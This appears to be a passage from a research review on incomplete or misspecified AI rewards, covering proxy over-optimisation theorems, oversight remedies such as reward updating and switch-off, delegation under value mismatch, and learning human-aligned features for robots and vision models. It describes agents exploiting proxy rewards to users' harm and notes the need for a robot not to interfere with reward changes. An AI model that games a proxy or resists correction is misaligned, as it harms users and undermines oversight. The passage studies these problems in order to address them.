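The agent first puts the 28 unused units of the budget into a without reducing b, and the user's utility rises to 14. A designer who checked at this point would probably be pleased. But every further unit of a has to come out of b. At 64 and 36, one more unit of a adds about 1/16 to utility, while one less unit of b subtracts about 1/12, so utility starts to fall. It drops below its starting level once a passes about 95, and ends at 10. It can't go any lower, because b has a floor of zero. Under the theorem's second condition, a much larger loss would require a lower floor.

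Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is their sum. The designers reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes they reward.

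Developers see this rise and fall in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with a reward learned from people's judgements, describes over-optimisation as pursuing a proxy in a way that first improves the true objective and then worsens it. This fits the theorem but isn't strong evidence for its mechanism, since a learned reward can be wrong in many ways besides leaving out a concern.

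The main criticism of the theorem is that it covers only rewards that drop attributes altogether. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this objection from Neth, who found the result insightful but limited. A reward could respond to every attribute and still be too simple.

Cross and colleagues show that such rewards can be disastrous too. In one of their models, the world has finitely many states, people rate each state from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the agent's ratings differ from theirs in at most a given fraction of states. If people rate no state as perfect, a single wrong rating can allow a catastrophe. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, which have four possible settings. Its ratings match people's on three of them, but it gives a rating of 1 to the setting that makes two trains crash, so it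 crashes them. With ten switches, one wrong rating among 1,024 settings could still cause a crash.

This result is weaker than that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who prove that *every* incomplete reward eventually does harm under their conditions. Cross and colleagues prove only that *some* harmful reward would pass the test, and training might never produce it. Still, their result means that including every attribute doesn't guarantee safety.

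### Holding the rest fixed, or updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. For both, they keep the compactness condition and also assume that the utility and the constraint are smooth, that utility is concave (so extra amounts of an attribute never become more valuable) and that the constraint is convex (so extra amounts never become easier to produce).

One remedy is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute at its starting value. The person sets the reward equal to her true utility with those attributes fixed. As long as they stay fixed, reward equals utility, so the robot can't gain reward without benefiting her. In the square-root example, b stays at 36, and the robot raises a to 64 and stops, giving a utility of 14.

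This remedy assumes that the robot can avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it. A car with no sensor for carsickness can't check whether it is keeping carsickness constant. It could try to limit changes to everything it does perceive, as some research on low-impact agents proposes, but driving someone to the airport requires many changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain hard to avoid unlisted effects reliably.

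*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that includes the theorem, describes another way to make a robot cautious. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind, and infers a range of utility functions she might have. It can then penalise side effects she never mentioned. But the dissertation also shows that learning from people has a limit, because a robot that takes orders never entirely stops making suboptimal choices if it has no representation of something the person cares about.

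The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the reward. At regular intervals, she checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new reward, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off. This doesn't help much by itself. In the worst case, before she can react, the robot destroys a huge amount of an attribute the reward omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. She can guarantee against a loss only by switching the robot off immediately.

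So they assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. It may take resources from an omitted attribute, but it puts everything it frees up into the attributes in its reward. The person can then choose a good reward by including the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the ones she currently cares about most per unit of budget. For small enough changes, anything that raises this reward also raises her utility, because the robot moves resources to where they do more good.

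In the square-root example, she would step in when a is 64 and b is 36. Her utility is then more sensitive to b (1/12) than to a (1/16), so she changes the reward to count only b. The agent moves units from a to b, and she stops it when each is at 50, where her utility is 14.14. If she returns too late, the agent will have moved all 100 units to b, and her utility will be back at 10.

This remedy therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and not to interfere when she changes its reward. She must also be able to see every attribute, including those she leaves out of the reward, and know how much each one currently matters to her. That may be realistic for content diversity, which a company can measure at some expense, but it is much less realistic for a concern she hasn't thought of.

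Combining the two remedies is guaranteed to reach the best possible state if the assumptions of both hold, though neither remedy is guaranteed to do so alone. At each step, the reward covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Suppose three attributes start at 64, 36 and 20, their total is limited to 120, and utility is again the sum of their square roots. The robot first changes the 64 and the 20 to 42 each, leaving the 36 fixed. It then changes one of the 42s and the 36 to 39 each. Further steps bring all three towards 40, which is the best state.

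### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect rewards to omit some concerns, and their comparison with contracts suggests why. People can't think of every circumstance, and writing down the ones they do think of takes effort. Sometimes they know what they want, but no known technique can train a system to pursue it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

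One lesson from economics is that it can be better not to reward something easy to measure. For example, a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. Similarly, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its reward for accommodating other drivers is unreliable.

This lesson doesn't always apply to machines. A mechanic with weaker incentives works less hard because effort is a burden to him. In the square-root example, cutting the agent's reward to a tenth wouldn't change its choice, because it would still get the most reward at 100 and 0. A weaker reward helps only if the agent's reward also includes something that favors the opposite choice.

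A more ambitious proposal is about how agents could fill the gaps in their rewards. Its example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, somebody puts a vase in the robot's path. The reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases would still walk around it. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would probably feel guilty. The law and the customs of her community supply terms that the contract leaves out.

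Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need something similar. A robot would have to predict which actions the community would judge wrong and count those judgements against the actions. They don't want designers to program a fixed set of norms, because norms vary too much between communities and situations.

For this reason, they also object to simply minimising a robot's impact. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care a great deal. A rule to leave everything as it was treats both cases the same, while someone who understands the community can often tell them apart.

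But norms can fill only the gaps that a community has views about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish learning a community's norms from learning an individual's preferences. Most people would agree that a driver shouldn't make passengers ill, so a car could learn that from norms. It would still have to find out that a particular passenger gets sick on winding roads, and notice when it is happening. Their proposal is also a research programme rather than a working method, so it has no result to compare with the theorem.

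### When a partial match is good enough

If rewards nearly always leave out some concern, a person needs a way to decide whether to use the agent anyway. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Herrmann and colleagues, gives conditions for when to do so.

They start with the strictest case, in which the person is willing to hand over any decision at all. Let u be her utility function and V the agent's. Suppose she could learn exactly what the agent believes and values. She should be willing to hand over every decision if and only if, for every pair of acts a and b and whatever she might learn about the agent,

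if E[u(a) | what she learns] > E[u(b) | what she learns], then E_agent[V(a)] > E_agent[V(b)].

Whenever the user would prefer a to b after learning everything about the agent, the agent must also prefer a to b. The proof also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough to expose any disagreement. An agent whose reward omits something the user cares about will usually fail to match her preferences in this way, because some pair of acts will differ mainly in the omitted concern. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, finds a similar condition for a single yes-or-no decision, where delegation is optimal exactly when the principal would decide as the agent does if she had its information.

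Most people don't need to hand over every decision, so Herrmann and colleagues also give a looser condition for the decisions she is likely to face. They treat each decision as a gamble that someone can accept or decline. The *expected loss* L is the average cost of mistakes, which are accepting a bad gamble or declining a good one. If she and the agent would face the same decisions, she should delegate when

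L(agent) ≤ L(herself).

In their first example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. Leaving it closed gives her 0. She doesn't know which value it contains, so she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob sees one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values, he would open the box unless the value he saw was 8, and she would get 2.33 on average by delegating to him.

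But Bob's values differ from Alice's. Opening the box is equally likely to be worth 4 more to him than to her or 3 less. In the first case he always opens it, and in the second he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5. If Alice delegates to him, she now gets about 1.92 on average. Her expected loss is 1.75 with Bob and 1.67 on her own, so she should decide for herself. Bob's better information raises her average payoff by 0.33, but the difference in values lowers it by 0.42.

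If opening the box were worth only half a point more or less to Bob, he would make the same choices he would make with her values. The mismatch would then not make her worse off, so she should delegate.

A second example in the paper doesn't support the conclusion that Herrmann and colleagues draw from it. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, so Alice would never open it on her own and would get nothing. Bob again sees one value that isn't in the box, and he judges sums of money roughly by their square roots. He charges 50 dollars, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should still delegate. But according to their table of outcomes, his choices are worth only about 23 dollars to her on average. Even if she paid him only when he opened the box, which he does half the time, she would pay 25 dollars on average, so she would do better on her own. At a fee of 20 dollars,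 delegating would be worthwhile despite the mismatch.

An agent with greater reach than the person will also face different decisions. To allow for this, Herrmann and colleagues subtract the gains G from accepting good gambles, which gives a score S = L − G. She should delegate when

S(agent, on the agent's decisions) ≤ S(herself, on her own decisions).

In one example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those and two better ones. They have the same values and the same information. Lower scores are better, and hers is −0.11 while his is −1.57, so she should delegate to him. His average payoff is also higher, at about 1.9 per box compared with 0.67 for her. The two measures can disagree in other cases, because the score also counts declining a good gamble as a cost. Even if Bob charged her 1 per box, which would make his interests differ from hers, she would still do better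 by delegating.

Letting an agent affect more things can also do harm, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. In the square-root example, an agent that could only use up the slack would raise the user's utility from 12 to 14, so she should use it. If the agent could also take from b, her utility would fall to 10, so she should not. The agent's reward is the same in both cases. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result in a more general setting. Unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a modest amount of information can make a reward useful.

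A person who is unsure of an agent's values can limit what it may do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who does not know whether an AI system's objective matches hers but lets it decide whom to treat. She can restrict how often it treats people and how much it learns about them. A cautious designer should delegate only the cases with the most uncertain outcomes, adding more predictable ones as she accepts more risk.

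All of these calculations require an estimate of how much the mismatch harms the user. Someone who has forgotten a concern will leave it out of this estimate too, and so will delegate too readily. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn from experience by sometimes delegating, sometimes deciding for herself, and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm converged on the better choice. They note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. For example, a passenger could safely learn from riding in a car that it makes her sick, but not how often it crashes.

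## Training a robot and a vision model to represent what people notice

After a person notices that an agent's reward leaves something out, the agent still needs a feature to represent it. For the self-driving cars, engineers chose a surrogate, such as jerk, and wrote its formula by hand. Features can also be trained on data from people. Researchers have done this with robot arms, using data from people physically moving the arm, and with vision models, using people's comparisons of photographs.

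### A push that the robot's features can't explain

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) consider a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. Suppose its reward is a weighted sum of two hand-written features, the height of its hand above the table and the tilt of the cup. The arm passes over a laptop, and the user pushes it aside because she is worried about a spill. Earlier methods treated any such push as evidence about the weights. But no weights on height and tilt can express "keep away from the laptop", so a robot that adjusts them will learn something she didn't mean.

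The robot therefore needs a way to tell that a correction fits none of its features. The method starts from a standard model in which people are more likely to choose a path the more reward it has:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β · R(τ)),

where τ is a path, θ is the list of weights and R is the reward they produce. The number β says how closely people's choices follow that reward. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and at a very high β people nearly always take the best one. Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from what the person does, and treat a low estimate as a sign that the robot's features can't explain her behaviour.

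A longer version of the work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, gives a formula for the case of a push:

β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²).

Here a is the push she gave, and a\* is the most efficient push that would have changed the robot's existing features by the same amount. If she wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, a and a\* are nearly the same, so β̂ is high and the robot updates its weights as usual. If she pushes sideways, height and tilt hardly change. The most efficient way to leave them unchanged is not to push at all, so a\* is close to zero, the existing features explain almost none of her push, and β̂ is low. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot prompts her to teach it a new feature.

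The test can go wrong in both directions. A clumsy push meant to correct the height also gives a low β̂. If she pushes the arm down because she is afraid it will hit a lamp, the robot will find that height explains the push well and infer that she wants the cup low.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

The person teaches the missing feature with what Bobu and colleagues call *feature traces*. She puts the arm where the feature is strong, here right over the laptop, and moves it to where the feature is weak, stopping when she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from other heights and in other directions. Unlike the passenger in Shapiro and Shachter's procedure, she doesn't have to rate anything. Bobu and colleagues point out that people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences, and a trace requires only that the feature keep getting weaker as the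 arm moves.

A neural network then learns a function φ, which takes the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects and returns a number for how strong the feature is. It learns from pairs of states. If s comes before s′ in the same trace, s should have the higher value, and the network's probability that it does is

P(s ≻ s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

With values of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability for every such pair. This alone would allow the values to fall from 10 to 5 along one trace and from 3 to 1 along another. So the researchers also pair the starting points of different traces, and pair their end points, and train the network towards a probability of 0.5 for these pairs.

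A few traces produce a lot of training data. One trace with 30 states contains 435 ordered pairs, so ten traces contain 4,350, plus 90 pairs of starting and end points. For features that don't run all the way from strong to weak, the person can roughly rate where a trace starts and ends.

The robot adds the finished feature to its reward with a weight of zero, and goes back to the push that it couldn't explain. It updates the weight by the rule

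θ′ = θ − α · (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)),

where Φ is the feature's total along a path, τ is the path the robot had planned, τ_H is that path as the push bent it, and α is a step size. The weights work as penalties in this rule. Suppose closeness to the laptop adds up to 8 along the planned path and 3 along the bent one, and α is 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The penalty on closeness then rises from 0 to 0.5, and the robot plans a new path that takes it into account.

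### How well the taught features worked

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach six features to a real arm with seven joints. The simplest was distance from the table. The hardest penalised being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. They compared each learned feature with the formula the expert had in mind at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The network needed only about four traces to learn distance from the table and from the laptop. With ten, it had learned the general shape of the two-object feature but not the detail. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because the network picked up accidental correlations between them, so the reported results use one or the other.

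They then tested whether a taught feature leads to a better reward. The robot had two features and lacked a third that mattered. They compared the approach with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. This method used a neural network that received the same two features and the raw positions. Its demonstrations were also longer than the traces, averaging 61 states compared with 39. The reward with the taught feature was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested. It also kept improving with more data, while the reward from inverse reinforcement learning showed no such trend.

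These comparisons average the error over randomly chosen positions, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a robot acts on the reward. A planner looks for the path that scores best, and the network may be badly wrong on that path. The most useful result on this question is a smaller one, in which Bobu and colleagues had a planner find the best paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal under each learned reward, then scored those paths on the true reward. The paths planned with the taught feature were significantly better than the rival's (p = .0001).

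In this experiment, the learned variable kept tracking the concern while an agent optimised it. Most work on learned features has not shown this, but the test was mild. The arm had limited reach, the planner only chose routes, and the concern was itself a formula, such as staying 0.3 metres from the laptop. Nobody tested whether the formula matched what someone with a laptop would want.

The evidence from ordinary users is weaker. Twelve people, eleven of them men and all with a technical background, taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = .0964), although with only 12 people a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Rewards built on their features were closer to the true reward than the rival method's, even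 though that method used expert demonstrations on the physical arm. But experts also supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the comparison measured only the error in the reward, not the quality of any planned paths. In the 2022 paper, where people taught every feature from scratch, Bobu and colleagues found that their method usually did better, but that the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

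The participants also taught features that the researchers had described to them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Carsickness would be especially difficult to teach because a passenger can't steer the car from "very sick" to "fine" in one smooth movement. Nausea also builds up over a journey, so no function of the car's current state could capture it, however many traces she gave.

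### Defining a human-aligned representation

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on what robots learn to represent, and proposed a general measure of how well a robot's representation matches a person's. Both receive observations of the same situation s, the robot through its sensors (o_R) and the person through her senses (o_H). Each then reduces these observations to a list of variables that matter for the task, φ_R(o_R) for the robot and φ_H(o_H) for the person. The alignment between the two is

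ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σₛ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R).

The first term measures how well the person's variables can be reconstructed from the robot's by the best linear map F, which multiplies the robot's variables by fixed numbers and adds them up. Bobu and colleagues allow only linear maps because learning a more complicated map would require a great deal of human data. The second term subtracts λ for every variable the robot uses, since irrelevant variables make accidental correlations more likely.

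Suppose the person thinks about the coffee task in terms of closeness to the laptop, c, and tilt, t. A robot with the features c + t and c − t is perfectly aligned apart from the size penalty, because half their sum is c and half their difference is t. A robot that uses 27 raw coordinates has all the information about closeness, but some error remains because distance isn't a linear function of coordinates. Its size penalty is 27λ. A robot that represents only tilt has a penalty of λ, but it can't recover closeness at all.

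That last robot could still get the best score. It does better than the robot with two features whenever its total error from ignoring the laptop is less than λ. A designer who gives too much weight to small representations will therefore prefer a robot that leaves out something the user cares about.

The measure is related to structural alignment. If the error is exactly zero, everything the person notices is a function of the robot's features. So if her utility depends only on what she notices, the robot can affect it only through those features, and a reward that depends on all of them meets Shapiro and Shachter's condition. A small error doesn't guarantee this, because the error is a total over all situations and can be small even if the representation fails completely in one of them. Failure in one situation was enough to crash the trains in Cross and colleagues' railway example. φ_H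 also omits things that harm people without their noticing, such as fumes they can't smell.

Bobu and colleagues found few studies that had measured anything like this quantity. In one, features that people taught one at a time had a third of the error of the raw observations. When the taught features were noisy, the error was about the same as with no features. They conclude that better structure improves alignment but requires more human effort, which can go into demonstrating tasks, building features or designing good training exercises.

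### Learning from odd-one-out judgements

Nobody can observe φ_H directly, but psychologists can ask people which things seem alike. In an *odd-one-out* task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong, which shows that she sees the other two as more alike. *What Matters to You?* (2023) applies this idea to robots, defining the alignment of a robot's visual representation by comparisons among three sequences of camera images. This matters for robots that work from cameras, because Bobu and colleagues gave their robot arm the positions of the objects directly. According to *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), earlier methods of this kind used hand-defined features or simple states such as positions, and had not been extended to images.

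The largest effort to train on such judgements is by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They think vision models are good at telling similar things apart, such as breeds of dog, but poor at representing the broad categories people use. One standard model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits in its representation, apparently because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

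They start from a public dataset called THINGS, with 4.7 million odd-one-out responses from 12,340 people to pictures of 1,854 objects. A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, x, and the similarity S of two pictures is the dot product of their lists. The probability that the model treats pictures i and j as the closest pair out of i, j and k is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

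In an invented example, suppose a lizard and a leaf have a similarity of 3, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the leaf 0. The model then picks the dog as the odd one out with a probability of about 0.84. If training swaps the first two similarities, the model picks the leaf with the same probability.

The researchers first build a "teacher". They pass the output of a large existing vision model through an affine map, x′ = Wx + b, and fit W and b to the human responses, leaving the model itself unchanged. A penalty stops W from distorting the space too much, so that the teacher keeps the model's fine distinctions. They fit the teacher to estimated probabilities rather than to single choices, so it also learns which triples people find hard. Its choices matched people's on 61.7 per cent of test triples. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and the highest achievable score was about 67 per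 cent because people often disagree with each other.

The teacher can then label any number of new triples. Muttenthaler and colleagues use it to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million, into clusters. They then draw triples with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and train other vision models, the "students", to give the same probabilities as the teacher on these triples. The training also penalizes the students for moving too far from their original settings.

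To test the students, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people at several levels of abstraction. The students improved most on triples from very different categories, where they matched the majority's choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time before training and 66 to 69 per cent afterwards. The average participant agreed with the rest of the group less often, 62 per cent of the time, because the majority's choice evens out individual differences. On fine distinctions within a category, most students rose from 46–58 per cent to 59–63 per cent, still short of the 66 per cent at which people agree with each other. The students also became more uncertain about triples that took people longer to answer. On the broad categories, there had been almost no correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times before training, and it rose to about 0.5.

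Training on people's judgements also helped with tasks that don't involve judging similarity. When the models had to learn each category from one labelled picture, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. It also improved on four tests where the training and test pictures come from different subgroups of a category. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people tend to get right, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are good evidence that the models learned something about how the world is organised, since imitating the survey answers alone wouldn't produce them.

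The training also made different students' representations more alike, which is a separate matter from whether models converge without any human data.

None of these experiments includes an agent. ImageNet-A comes closest to a stress test, but its pictures were fixed in advance. An agent with a reward defined on a student's representation could search for situations in which that representation is wrong, and with agreement on only two-thirds of triples, there could be many to find. Similarity also differs from value. A person may judge a mug and a vase to be alike and still care much more about one of them breaking. The experiment therefore shows agreement on the judgements it tested and better generalisation to new pictures, but it doesn't show that the representation would remain accurate when an agent optimises a reward based on it. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their models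 ignore the context of a judgement, that people differ across cultures, and that human judgement is flawed enough that perfect agreement may be undesirable.

### Getting the features from a language model

Both methods need a lot of cooperation from people. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so some researchers now use them to propose the features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which the user says what is wrong. If she says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model GPT-4o makes up to three edits to the robot's list of features. It adds distance from the laptop and writes the code to compute it, generalises this feature to all electronic devices so that she won't have to repeat the correction for her phone, and removes features that seem irrelevant,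 such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

The researchers tested FLEX in small grid worlds where the robot must reach a goal while avoiding things such as hot kitchen appliances. They scored the robot's behaviour on the true reward, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. Each column below shows a different kind of fault in the robot's initial features.

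| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One free-form request to the language model | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Like the path-planning test on the robot arm, this experiment measures what an agent does with its features, which is the right kind of evidence. But a nine-by-nine grid gives an optimiser very little to exploit, and the researchers chose faults that FLEX's three edits can repair.

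Removing features is the riskiest edit, because a wrong removal creates the kind of omission that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a language model makes this mistake by having it mark which of the 19 numbers describing an arm, a table, a laptop and a person were relevant to an instruction. With clear instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop", the model found all the relevant numbers, along with some irrelevant ones. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed about 9 per cent of the relevant numbers. Adding a step in which a language model used a demonstration to work out what the person meant removed many false alarms, but the method still missed about 12 per cent of the relevant numbers.

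Hwang and colleagues therefore penalise the reward for depending on numbers that the language model marks as irrelevant, rather than deleting those numbers, so that the demonstrations can overrule a wrong mark. On a real robot arm, they used each learned reward to choose a path from a fixed set, and measured how much worse that path was than the truly best one. The shortfall was 44.8 per cent smaller with their method than with a reward that used language without any marking. With perfect marks it would have been 59.4 per cent smaller, so the language model's errors removed about a quarter of the possible improvement.

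*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* also reports a study in which 12 people typed corrections to a simulated arm and rated FLEX higher than the method that only adds features. The participants worked from assigned preferences rather than their own, and a language model could easily guess the assigned ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. In the coffee task, for example, a good system is supposed to learn to ignore a wooden bowl included as a distraction. But someone who had inherited that bowl from her grandmother might care about it more than the laptop, and the robot couldn't learn that from the language model's general knowledge.

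## Inferring a person's concepts together with their goals

Someone who carries every cup of coffee in a wide curve around her grandmother's bowl probably cares about the bowl. *Inverse reinforcement learning* turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it.

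In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. In the largest real-world use they know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps data, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

In its Bayesian form, the method scores each candidate reward R by

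P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R).

Here ζ is the path the person took, P(R) is how plausible the reward was beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is how likely she was to take that path if R was what she wanted. That likelihood is a product over her steps:

P(ζ | R) = ∏ₜ π_{R,T}(aₜ | sₜ),

where π_{R,T}(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s. To calculate it, the machine has to work out what she would plan to do, which requires the task's *dynamics* T, a description of where each action leads. The machine normally uses its own T. The method therefore assumes that she plans with the same description of the task as the machine does.

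### The gap in the wall

Suppose a woman often walks to a café on the far side of a long wall. The walk takes four minutes through a gap in the wall and ten minutes round the end, and each minute costs her one unit of reward. She has never noticed the gap, so she walks round. (The numbers here are invented.)

The machine represents the gap and considers two explanations. Either she doesn't mind the gap, or she dislikes it so much that using it would reduce her reward by another 12 units. Few people dislike gaps, so the machine initially gives the second explanation a probability of 10 per cent. Like the model behind the robot arm, it also assumes that people choose a route with probability proportional to exp(β · reward), with β = 0.5.

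Someone who didn't mind the gap would then walk round with a probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.95 for someone who disliked it. The machine assigns a probability of 69 per cent to her disliking the gap after one walk, and 98 per cent after two. More data makes the mistake worse, because each walk is further evidence against the machine's only alternative explanation, which is that she doesn't mind the gap.

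### Adding construals

The machine could avoid this mistake by considering that she may not know about the gap. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, propose inferring a person's reward together with her *construal*, the simplified picture of the task she plans with. Their example is a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane because she doesn't know it is there. An observer who assumes she knows might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

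The idea comes from a psychological theory called value-guided construal, which Ho and colleagues published in 2022. On this theory, people leave out details because keeping track of them takes effort. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, write the value of a construal C, a set of objects to attend to, as

V(π_C) − |C|,

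where V(π_C) is how well the person really does if she plans as though only the objects in C existed, and |C| is the number of objects. They imagine a driver overtaking a car while a second car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Say that a plan based on the two moving cars is worth 10, and a plan that overlooks the one in the passing lane is worth 2. The parked car makes no difference to the plan. Attending to both moving cars then scores 10 − 2 = 8, attending only to the car ahead scores 2 − 1 = 1, and attending to all three scores 10 − 3 = 7. She does best to ignore the parked car.

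To infer a construal from behaviour, Rane and colleagues add it to the Bayesian formula:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃), with P(ζ | R, T̃) = ∏ₜ π_{R,T̃}(aₜ | sₜ).

T̃ is her construal of the task's dynamics. For each pair of a reward and a construal, the machine computes what she would do if that construal were accurate and compares this with what she did.

In the café example, suppose the machine initially gives a 30 per cent chance that she has missed the gap. If she has, she is certain to walk round, whether or not she dislikes gaps. After she walks round twice, the joint model gives an 82 per cent chance that she missed the gap and a 26 per cent chance that she dislikes it.

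The result depends heavily on that 30 per cent. If the machine had started with 5 per cent, it would now be 66 per cent confident that she dislikes the gap. She would behave almost the same way whether she missed the gap or disliked it, so two walks give the machine little evidence about which is true.

### How much ignoring construals can cost

Using a 2021 result by Viano and colleagues, Rane and colleagues give a limit on the loss from ignoring construals. Suppose one machine learns with the joint model and another with the reward-only model, and each then acts in the real task. The difference between what they earn is at most

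γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, and |R|max is the size of the largest reward. The last term is the largest difference between the real and construed dynamics in where any single action leads. It is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no outcomes in common.

Rane and colleagues call this bound tight, and conclude that the risk grows rapidly as the mismatch grows or as later rewards count for more. But the bound provides little information about their own kind of example. If the real gap lets her through and the construed wall stops her, the mismatch is 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180. Every policy's total reward must then lie between −10 and 10, so the difference can't exceed 20. For an overlooked gap, the bound is lower than the limit set by the reward range only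 if γ is below 0.5.

The bound is more informative about slight misconceptions. If someone overestimates by one percentage point the chance that a door is locked, the mismatch is 0.02 and the bound is 1.8. Even then, the bound is only an upper limit, so an experiment is needed to show whether ignoring construals does any harm.

### The maze experiments

Rane and colleagues built small mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blocks. The blocks are impassable, except that some contain a light blue square, called a notch, that people can walk through. In the accompanying story, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant.

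The researchers simulated four walkers, one for each combination of preferred goal and awareness of notches, and sent each through three mazes. They gave the resulting 12 paths to a reward-only model and a joint model. The two models did about equally well on the walkers who understood notches. The walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches was the hard case, since it reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The reward-only model assigned a high probability to this walker preferring yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

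The joint model could do so because the mazes differed. In one, the walker could reach the pink goal without notches and went there, which someone who preferred yellow would have had no reason to do. With only the other two mazes, the joint model's result would have been as ambiguous as in the example of the woman who walks round the wall.

One hundred people then watched replays of the same paths. They answered whether each walker realised that it was possible to walk through notches and whether each walker preferred pink.

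| Walker | People who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

Most people got the hard case right, which the reward-only model can't explain. The joint model's answers also correlated more closely with people's (0.97) than the reward-only model's did (0.76). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

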